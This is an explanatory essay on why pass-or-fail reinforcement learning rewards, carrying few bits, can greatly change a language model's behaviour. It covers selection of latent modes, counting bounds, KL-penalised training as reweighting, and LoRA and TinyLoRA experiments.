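# How a few bits of training signal can change a language model's behaviour a lot

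## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models are programs that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict text, in a long stage called pretraining. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then turn it into a product such as a chat assistant or a solver of mathematics problems. Much recent post-training uses very little feedback. The model writes an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, a program checks the final answer, and the training procedure receives only a pass or a fail. Yet this training can change the model's behaviour a lot. One explanation is that the feedback selects patterns of behaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining.

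One well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it on problems with checkable answers. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between prescribed tags, but did not grade the reasoning itself. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It increasingly went back over its own steps and tried alternatives. Its responses grew steadily longer, with a jump late in the run when the engineers doubled the maximum length.

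A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, which it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, failure is so predictable that the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining, where each token offers roughly three bits for most of the run. DeepSeek's training had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, so its verdicts on correctness came to at most 5.3 million bits, about 670 kilobytes. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was pretrained on roughly 10¹³ tokens of text by the Oxford essay's estimate, which at three bits each is over five million times as much. These figures are upper limits on the information available, and a model may absorb far less.

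### How the training works

In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. With the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", it has to predict "ferry" from "The", then "leaves" from "The ferry", and so on. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples.

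Software generates text by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text so far and running the model again. Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to many continuations, some common and some very rare. A model's behaviour on a prompt is therefore a probability distribution over whole continuations, and post-training changes that distribution.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with good answers and train it to imitate the answers token by token. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces a rollout, one complete attempt from prompt to final answer, and a scoring rule assigns the rollout a reward. An outcome reward is a single score for the whole rollout, often only pass or fail.

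The reward reaches the weights through a policy gradient, a training rule that makes the model's own rewarded rollouts more likely and its unrewarded ones less likely. DeepSeek's version compares rollouts within a group. For each question the model produced 16 of them, and the rule gave rollout *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, the number

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

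Suppose four of the 16 rollouts are correct, and each correct rollout scores one point and each incorrect one zero. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training then uses that number to raise or lower the probability of every token in the rollout, whether or not that token contributed to the answer. If all 16 rollouts fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group's rewards until it produces at least one correct rollout.

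Most training of this kind also includes a penalty for drifting too far. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the usual objective as the expected reward minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a prompt *x* and possible responses *y*, the divergence is

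D(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(y|x) · log₂ [ p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x) ].

The penalty is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. Clay and colleagues argue that, because of this penalty, one can understand post-training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. DeepSeek's run fits that description less well than the formula suggests. The company multiplied the penalty by only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model being trained. Experiments are needed to show whether such training stays within what the pretrained model could already do.

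### Modes and selection

A pretrained model's behaviour can change drastically without further training. Given the prompt "The tutor leaned over and told Maria what to do with her savings:", a capable pretrained model will tend to continue with something about interest and risk. If "swindler" replaces "tutor", it will tend to continue with something about a guaranteed return and a deadline. The two continuations might not share a sentence, even though the weights are the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that singling out one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits. At that rate, even a three-token word takes no more than about 50 bits.

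The swindler's pitch is an example of a latent mode, a coherent pattern of behaviour that the pretrained model can already produce but seldom does by default. Selection means changing how often a model uses its existing modes, without building a new one. Selection by a prompt lasts for only one text. Training can make it last longer by altering the weights, so that the swindler's manner appears even when no prompt mentions a swindler.

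"Can already produce" needs a limit, because a language model gives practically every string of tokens some probability above zero, and without a limit every behaviour would count as latent. A workable limit is whether the behaviour appears among the rollouts that a training run can sample. Clay and colleagues tested this with a toy task that rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that began by producing it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. Those two models differ in more than their starting rates, but the researchers also fine-tuned some models towards the quotation and others away from it before reinforcement learning. The models tuned towards it learned quickly, and those whose chance of producing it was close to zero failed completely. This failure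 depended on the pass-or-fail reward. With a dense reward, which gives partial credit for near misses, a model can learn behaviour that starts with negligible probability.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a similar threshold in small models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. The pretrained models varied their choices between moves, as the player in their training data had, and training on outcome rewards made them consistently choose whichever move the reward favoured. When the right move was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups of attempts in which the move would win predicted the result, and a run had even odds of learning the move when that number was about 35. So whether a mode counts as latent depends partly on how long training lasts.

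### Size and novelty

The size of a change is how much the model's outputs differ before and after it. One can measure this by the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions, or more simply by how often the model behaves differently. The novelty of a change is the fewest bits needed to specify the new model, given the pretrained model and the training procedure.

Either of the two can be large while the other is small. Suppose a pretrained model writes in the swindler's manner 1% of the time, and training raises this to 99% without changing the manner itself. Nearly every response is now of a different kind, and the KL divergence is about 6.5 bits per response. Yet given the pretrained model, a very short instruction is enough to describe the whole change. Suppose instead that training teaches the model 1,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers, which it gives only on request.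 Its ordinary behaviour stays the same, but the numbers take about 33,000 bits to write down, and nothing in the pretrained model could have supplied them.

This notion of novelty is close to task complexity as defined by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity, given a pretrained model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to the model's weights. No general method can compute this length, but any program that reaches the score puts an upper bound on it.

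### Where the idea came from

*Simulators* (2022) is an early statement of the view that one model holds many modes. A writer using the name janus posted the essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, when readers were arguing over whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was an agent with goals. The essay answers by distinguishing the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and processes that appear in its text. The simulator resembles a law of physics, a fixed rule that takes the text so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. Given a prompt about a desperate smuggler of radioactive material, GPT-3 would work out bribes and visas, and given another prompt it would produce a character with the opposite aims. The essay cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who had likened GPT-3 to "a chameleon that can take the shape of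 many different agents".

A poor answer may therefore reveal little about what a model can do. The same laws of physics govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so the exam tests the students and not the physics. In the same way, janus argued, a test of GPT-3 measures what one prompt brings out. The essay draws mostly on long experience of using GPT-3 and offers no controlled experiments. It concerns models trained purely to predict, which it contrasts with the agents that reinforcement learning tends to produce. Extending the idea to post-training is a further step, which Anthropic's *The persona selection model* later took for the character of AI assistants.

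The other source is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues named in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers (about 750,000 tokens), without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

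Human judges then compared the resulting model with other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65%. It also did better than a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The model could hold a conversation of several exchanges even though its training set contained none, and adding 30 such dialogues greatly improved this ability. This is roughly what we would expect if training selected an ability the model already had, since 30 dialogues are very few for learning conversation from scratch.

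The experiment was a weak test of capability, though, because judges who choose the answer they prefer reward tone and format, which the hypothesis says post-training supplies. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on 1,000 LIMA-style examples with models trained on 1,000 examples from a single task. The task-specific models did far better on mathematics and multi-step reasoning. It is hard to say whether this refutes the hypothesis because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, the original wording never defines "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". They use a count of bits to make the hypothesis precise.

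### The claim in two parts

Applied to cases such as DeepSeek's, these ideas yield a selection claim and a bandwidth claim.

The selection claim is that when a small training signal changes a model's behaviour a lot, it mostly selects behaviour the pretrained model could already produce. If this is right, the new behaviour should appear in samples from the pretrained model, even if rarely, and a suitable prompt or a handful of examples should often bring it out. Success under pass-or-fail rewards should depend heavily on how common the behaviour was initially. The claim would be much weaker if outcome rewards regularly gave models abilities that no practical amount of sampling or prompting could draw from their pretrained versions.

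The bandwidth claim is that the number of bits in the training signal limits the novelty of a change but not its size. Once the pretrained weights and the training procedure are fixed, including the questions and the random draws, the resulting model depends only on the rewards. The bandwidth claim could be true even if the selection claim were false. A short program can print a million digits of π, and a long training run might likewise turn a few bits of reward into an elaborate skill that the pretrained model lacked. Such a skill would have low novelty by the definition above, because the procedure's computation does not count towards the extra bits.

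Researchers still disagree about selection. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites some work arguing that outcome rewards extend the pretrained model and other work arguing that they mostly sharpen the distribution it already had. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, any post-training algorithm using outcome rewards may need exponentially many reward queries to improve significantly on the pretrained model. Practical training seldom starts from the worst case. For example, DeepSeek's pretrained model already got 15.6% of its AIME attempts right before it received any rewards.

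## Theory: what a limit on bits restricts

The bandwidth claim rests on a counting argument. The final model depends only on the rewards if we fix the pretrained weights, the algorithm, the prompts, the environment the model acts in, and the random seed (a number that determines every random draw). These fixed inputs determine the first rollouts, the rewards for those rollouts then determine the first update, and so on to the end of the run.

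A run with n pass-or-fail verdicts has 2ⁿ possible reward records, so it can end in at most 2ⁿ different models. Anyone who has the other ingredients can replay the run from its record and obtain the final model exactly. Let K(x | y) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y. Then

K(final model | everything except the rewards) ≤ n + c,

where the constant c covers the instruction to replay the run. The left-hand side is the novelty of the change, so n verdicts can add at most about n bits of novelty.

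*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) presents the same idea for supervised learning as a message between two people. Alice and Bob have the same starting model, training algorithm and inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels one at a time and both train on each as it arrives, so they finish with identical models even though she never sends any weights. In reinforcement learning she would send rewards instead, and Bob could generate the rollouts himself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) also measures a trained network by encoding its training process, because the size of the weights file can greatly overstate how much the network learned.

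Alice can use short codes for verdicts that Bob already expects, so n verdicts often take fewer than n bits. If a rollout passes with probability p, its verdict takes on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) works this out for groups of eight rollouts: 0.81 bits per rollout when two pass and 0.54 when only one does. Repeated answers lower the count further. Suppose 16 attempts at a question with one correct answer produce only five different answers. Either one of those five is correct or none is, which leaves six possible patterns of verdicts, and the whole group carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

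### What the bound rules out

The 1,000 random telephone numbers from earlier need about 33,000 bits. If a model has to learn them by guessing, with 10,000 verdicts as its only source of information about the numbers, the training run can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different models. Each of these can recite at most one complete list. There are about 2³³⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so the chance that the run can reach the right one is at most about 2⁻²³⁰⁰⁰, whatever the training algorithm.

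A tight limit on bits leaves room for a change that follows one rule everywhere, but excludes changes that vary arbitrarily from case to case. One bit is enough to specify that a bilingual model should always answer in French. If a coin toss instead decides between French and English for each of 1,000 topics, specifying the results takes 1,000 bits. The second change is smaller, since about half the answers stay in English, but it needs a thousand times as much information.

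A short description also limits overfitting. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a model's compressed size to bound how far its rewards in training can differ from its rewards on new prompts. In the simplest version of such a bound, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model compresses to C bits with the help only of things settled before anyone drew the N training prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

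training average − average on new prompts ≤ √[ (C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ].

For 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, a ten-bit change can lose at most about 7 percentage points on new prompts. For a 10,000-bit change, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The published bound includes another term because a finite number of rollouts gives only an estimate of the expected reward on each prompt. A short reward record does not automatically provide this guarantee, because replaying a run requires the training prompts and C cannot depend on them.

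### Why the bound does not limit size

The limit of 2ⁿ models does not restrict how different those models can be. Suppose a model answers in French half the time and in English the other half. A developer samples one rollout, which happens to be in French, scores it +1 or −1, and takes a single, very large policy-gradient step. A score of +1 produces a model that almost always answers in French, and a score of −1 produces one that almost always answers in English. The KL divergence between these two models grows without limit as the step gets larger, even though the score carries only one bit. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding point about choosing among finished training runs in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. The choice conveys at most log₂(number of runs) bits, but one bit is enough to pick a perfect candidate over a poor one.

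Other features of training, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and any KL penalty, do limit the size of the change. Even a cap on how far the weights move may not restrict behaviour much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that a small change in the weights can greatly change behaviour, especially in large models.

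### A worked example

Suppose a pretrained model is a mixture of two modes. It uses mode A in 99.9% of rollouts, where it passes 20% of tasks, and mode B in the other 0.1%, where it passes 60%. Before training, the model passes about 20% of tasks overall, so B is almost undetectable from its test score. In a code optimised for these frequencies, specifying B takes log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 10 bits. Ten bits are therefore enough to specify a model that always uses B, and so behaves differently from the original in nearly every rollout.

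How many verdicts would single out B? Imagine an observer who knows both pass rates and receives the verdicts on a series of rollouts, all from the same unknown mode. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 999 on B. A pass is three times as likely under B as under A, so each pass adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of evidence for B. A fail is half as likely under B, so each fail takes away 1 bit. If the rollouts do come from B, the average gain is

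0.6 × 1.58 − 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.55 bits per rollout.

The observer needs about 10 bits to bring the odds to even, which takes about 18 rollouts. Another 12 or so rollouts raise the probability of B to 99%.

Training has to change how often the model itself uses each mode. A simple rule multiplies the odds on B at each step by exp(0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 1.04, where 0.1 is the learning rate and 0.4 is the gap between the pass rates. The odds become even after about 173 steps, and B reaches 99% after about 290. The change would look sudden from outside, although the rule stays the same throughout. At step 100, B accounts for only 5% of rollouts and the overall pass rate is 22%. By step 230, those figures are 91% and 56%. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in an idealised reasoning task, the odds against the correct step also shrink by at least a constant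 factor at each update. For a given factor, the number of updates needed grows with the logarithm of the starting odds.

The rule assumes that the pass rate of each mode is known. In a real run, these rates have to be estimated from sampled rollouts, and at the start only one in 1,000 comes from B. With 512 rollouts per step, as in DeepSeek's run, about 60% of the first steps would contain no example of B. Collecting the observer's 18 rollouts at that rate would require sampling about 18,000. Over 290 steps, the model would produce nearly 150,000 rollouts, whose verdicts would carry more than 100,000 bits, although 10 bits are enough to specify the choice. Most of those bits record which attempts happened to succeed.

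The simplest policy gradient is slower still, because its expected push on a mode is proportional to how often the model samples that mode. Let each mode have one adjustable score, let the model convert the scores to probabilities with the standard exponential formula (the softmax), and let w be the current share of B. The logarithm of the odds then rises per step by

2 × 0.1 × 0.4 × w(1 − w).

This comes to 0.00008 at the start, compared with 0.04 under the first rule, and B needs about 14,000 steps to reach 99%. Neither rule describes a real network exactly, because both modes share the same weights in a network. But they show why a rarer mode needs many more rollouts to find but only a few more bits to specify. If B were a thousand times rarer, specifying it would take 20 bits instead of 10, while finding a single example would take a million rollouts on average. The small models that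 never learned Clay and colleagues' film quotation failed because they lacked examples, even though specifying the quotation would have taken few bits.

### Reward with a KL penalty as reweighting

The update rule in the example is a case of a more general result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the usual training objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighted copy of the pretrained model. For one prompt, with reward r(y) for response y and penalty weight β, training seeks the distribution p that maximises

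J(p) = E_p[r(y)] − β·D(p ‖ p_old).

The claim is that the best p is

p*(y) = p_old(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for any β. Taking logarithms of the formula for p* and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log[p*(y)/p_old(y)] + β·log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J, the terms in p_old cancel and leave

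J(p) = β·log Z − β·D(p ‖ p*).

The first term is the same for every p. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A pass-or-fail reward multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the passing responses. The size of the change depends on β and the starting pass rate. With β = 0.5, a pass rate of 20% rises to about 65%. With β = 0.001, the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰ and the model almost never fails. Without the penalty, an optimal model could put all its probability on a single passing response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and link it to the repetitive, less fluent text that researchers had seen after reward training in translation, summarisation and other tasks.

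In the mixture example, suppose training can change only the shares of the two modes. The reward for a mode is then its pass rate, and the optimum multiplies the odds on B by exp(0.4/β). Raising B's share to 99% in one step requires β ≈ 0.035. The step-by-step rule uses the same formula with β = 10, a much stronger penalty, but with divergence measured from the latest model at each step. Taking 290 of these steps has the same total effect as the single step. Replacing the reference model during a run, as DeepSeek did, also lets small permitted changes add up to a large one.

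Without the restriction to shares, training could reweight each rollout separately, and even removing every failure would raise B's share only from 0.1% to 0.3%, because A's passing rollouts would remain and far outnumber B's. B takes over only if A's failures on some tasks make the model less likely to use A on others. A network may well generalise this way, since it uses the same weights for all tasks, but the reward formula does not guarantee it.

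The formula also doesn't prove the selection claim, even though it only rescales probabilities that the pretrained model already assigned. Those include the probabilities of responses too rare for anyone to sample. If a reward accepts only correct proofs of a hard theorem, then as β approaches zero the optimum becomes the pretrained distribution restricted to those proofs, however improbable they were. A real training run may never get near this optimum, and the network may be unable to represent it.

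Practice departs from the theory in other ways. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run when it reaches a chosen KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments with human feedback.

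### How much one label can reveal

Donoway and colleagues make the bolder claim that a single yes-or-no label can supply many more bits than the one it seems to contain, an effect they call hypothesis collapse. If a learner is considering m equally likely rules, one of which governs the data, and sees an example that only one rule fits, its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ m bits to zero. They use this to explain how a few examples could bring out an ability that a model already has.

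The conditions of the paper's proposition do not allow this. They require that exactly one rule predicts the observed label, and that the rules divide evenly among the k possible labels, so that m/k of the m rules predict each one. Together these conditions require m/k = 1, so there must be as many labels as rules. A yes-or-no label can then decide between only two rules, which takes one bit. Singling out one of eight rules, as in the paper's illustration, requires eight possible labels, and such a label carries three bits. The paper also states that the mutual information between label and rule can reach log₂ m even when the label's entropy is small. But mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another, can never exceed the entropy of either.

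A version without the second condition works, but it needs luck. Suppose that 1,024 rules are equally likely and that on a certain input one of them predicts "yes" and the other 1,023 predict "no". A "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits, but its probability is only 1 in 1,024. A "no" eliminates a single rule and supplies about 0.0014 bits. The average over both outcomes is about 0.011 bits. The paper's general limit, that one example contributes at most the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m bits, likewise holds on average, but a lucky label can exceed it.

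Reward training has the same structure. A success on a task that the model passes once in 1,000 attempts carries about 10 bits, while each failure carries almost none. DeepSeek's scoring rule also gives rare successes more weight. A lone pass among 16 rollouts scores +3.87, more than twice the score of each pass when four succeed. In the mixture example, the observer gains 0.55 bits per verdict if the rollouts come from B. But that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so before the observer knows the mode, it should expect only about 0.00055 bits per verdict.

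A weaker version of the explanation for why a few examples can have a large effect still holds. In their appendix, Donoway and colleagues distinguish the bits in a label from the total improvement on later inputs, which can be far larger. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer each prompt in French or English. A single label, used once in training, carries one bit and settles the language of every later answer. Without that label, there would be one bit of uncertainty about the language of each answer, or a million bits over a million prompts.

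### Other ways information enters

The counting bound treats everything except the rewards as known, so information that enters by another route, such as tool outputs, does not count towards n. At three bits per token, a 2,000-token web page that a model reads during a rollout contains about 6,000 bits. If the rollout passes, training makes the tokens that the model wrote after reading the page more likely, and those tokens may repeat what was on it. A run with few bits of reward could therefore store many new facts.

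Prompts can matter even when the rewards are random. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an openly released language model, with rewards decided by coin toss. They replaced each mathematics question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, they recorded no score above 23%. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so the gain depended on what the model had already learned and on the instruction in the prompt.

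The designer's choices also supply bits. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints 16 times each on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one, which started at 2.5%, never finished above 9.5%. The same rewards can evidently have very different effects on different starting models. But the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 percentage points on average, so most of the rise to 80.0% comes from picking the best of 16 runs by score, a choice that can supply up to four bits. Engineers make many such choices when they set learning rates, filter prompts and discard failed runs. An engineer who tried 1,000 configurations and kept the one that happened to end in mode B would have supplied about 10 bits, the number needed to specify that mode.

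A single reward verdict carries little information, but DeepSeek's run could have supplied 5.3 million bits in total, enough in principle to specify about 160,000 random telephone numbers. A limit that large allows for a lot of new behaviour, so the counting bound alone cannot show that training only selected among behaviours the model already had.

Answer keys are harder to classify. A key to a list of private telephone numbers contains information that a model could not work out by reasoning, and each right-or-wrong verdict conveys at most one bit of it. In mathematics, as Mao and colleagues point out, the question already determines the answer. A reasoner with unlimited time would therefore learn nothing from the key, but a real model learns a lot from it because its computation is limited.

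### Short descriptions and long computations

The length of a description doesn't measure how much computation it takes to carry out. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes eight bits. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computation, and they built up a good deal of internal structure. All three rules have equally short descriptions, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

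AlphaZero is the best-known example of a system that has a short description but takes a long computation to produce. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with a network of random weights, gave the system the rules of chess but no human games, and had it play itself. Each game ended in a score of −1, 0 or +1. After four hours, the system outperformed Stockfish, then a leading chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the final version won 28 games and drew 72. Training used 44 million games, generated on 5,000 specialised processors.

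With three possible results, each game gives at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so all the games together give at most about 70 million bits (9 megabytes). Even this overstates the new information, because the learning algorithm and the seed determine the moves, and the moves and the rules determine the result. A program containing the rules, the algorithm and the seed could regenerate the final network without any record of results. Measured by description length, the length of the shortest such program, training added almost nothing, yet Finzi and colleagues note that the network ended with megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which computation can increase even though it can barely increase description length. Epiplexity is roughly the length of the program that best accounts for the data within a fixed limit on running time.

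The bandwidth claim therefore holds for AlphaZero, since the final network can be described briefly given the rules and the procedure. The selection claim does not hold, because a network with random weights contains no strong chess player to select. AlphaZero is an imperfect comparison for language models, though, because it learned from more than the result of each game. Before each move it searched through 800 simulated continuations, and it trained its network to match the move preferences the search produced. This gave it a detailed target for every position, which a language model trained on plain outcome rewards does not get.

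*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains the contrast by the number of bits each kind of training must supply. Systems such as AlphaZero had to learn everything through reinforcement, so they needed enormous numbers of games. A language model has already learned most of what a task requires, and a few bits directly about success can be enough to teach it the rest. The essay argues that the relevance of the bits matters more than their number, because imitating a model's own successful rollouts token by token works less well than a policy gradient, although imitation seems to use far more bits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those rollouts itself. The only outside information in them is which ones passed, and a policy gradient receives that too.

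The essay also argues that outcome rewards could not teach a model a language from scratch, because a language takes too many bits. Expert chess is complex too, but AlphaZero could learn it by playing because good chess follows from a page of rules. A language includes thousands of conventions that cannot be worked out from first principles, such as "chien" being the French word for dog. A model has to learn these from data, and a pass-or-fail reward would supply at most one bit per attempt.

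## Measurements: how many bits a large change needs

A limit on how much new information a training run can supply does not show how much a useful change needs. Researchers have studied the amount needed by restricting how many bits training can write into a model, then checking how much of the usual improvement remains.

### Supply and storage

Most of these experiments rely on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model frozen. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. For each matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices A and B and uses

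W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scale. If W has m rows and k columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r therefore sets the size of the adapter, which has r(m + k) trainable numbers, or parameters. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab compared the size of such adapters with the number of bits that rewards supply. They trained Meta's pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each verdict on an attempt supplies at most one bit, so the whole run supplies at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, and training it alone worked as well as training all eight billion weights, within the noise of the runs. In larger experiments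 with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, training adapters of several ranks improved the model almost as fast as full training, and the model's reasoning grew longer with both methods.

Supervised fine-tuning on large sets of example answers needed more adapter capacity. Low-rank adapters at first kept up with full training but then fell behind, the smallest ones soonest. We would expect this difference from the number of bits each method supplies. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text carries about one bit per token, so a 1,000-token example answer supplies about 1,000 bits, while the pass-or-fail reward for a rollout of the same length supplies at most one. In a policy gradient, the rollout fixes the direction of the update and the reward sets only its sign and strength, so the update can't carry more information about the task than the reward does. An algorithm that also trained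 the model to predict how its environment responds might escape this limit, and the model could then learn much more from each attempt.

To compare parameters with bits, we also need to know how many bits each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the rate for adapters. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens with 2,048 options for each token, so every sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 604. Adapters on a very small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. At 2 bits each, 3 million parameters can hold 6 million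 bits, about 19 times what the verdicts supplied.

Pretraining did not increase the amount of arbitrary information an adapter could store. Once Tan and colleagues let training rescale the model's outputs, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a randomly initialised network and 2.96 on a pretrained one. So if a pretrained model learns a task from very few bits, it must be because of what the model already contains.

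However, an adapter with this much spare capacity cannot show how few bits would have been enough. That requires an adapter whose capacity is much smaller than the supply of bits.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Rank 1 is the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter, and on a model with billions of weights it still has millions of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a method called TinyLoRA that can go down to a single one. For each weight matrix, they compute the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation UΣVᵀ that ranks the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. They keep the two strongest directions and freeze them. The new matrix is

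W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where each P is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many weight matrices share the same ones.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 verdicts, which carried at most 90,000 bits. Training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, 208 bits in total, raised its score on held-out problems from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training a single number added about four points. The 13 numbers could retain at most 208 bits of the information in the verdicts, about 0.2% of the 90,000-bit maximum.

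Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions did much worse than reward training with the same adapters. It reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reward training.

The number of trained parameters needed depended heavily on the starting model. Llama needed about 500 to reach 85%, and barely improved with fewer than five. In general, Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same score. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. In that case, Qwen's low requirement would be a good example of selection but a poor guide to other models and tasks.

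Model size also mattered. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 66% of the improvement from full training, while training 16 numbers gave the 3-billion-parameter version only 29%. We would expect this if larger models contain more modes to select from, but the experiment does not test that explanation directly.

The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 76% in the runs described above, but at 88.2% in a second set of results, which used harder training problems. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% figure from an earlier study. In the second set, training 13 numbers raised the score to 91.8%, and full training raised it to 91.7%. If 88.2% better reflects what the untrained model can do with a suitable prompt, about 12 of the 15 points gained in the first set-up may have come from learning the answer format,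 because the reward required an exact match and counted a correct answer in the wrong form as a failure. Differences in how the two evaluations sampled or extracted answers could also explain the gap between the starting scores. A simple test would be to put a few correctly formatted answers in the untrained model's prompt and score it again in the first set-up.

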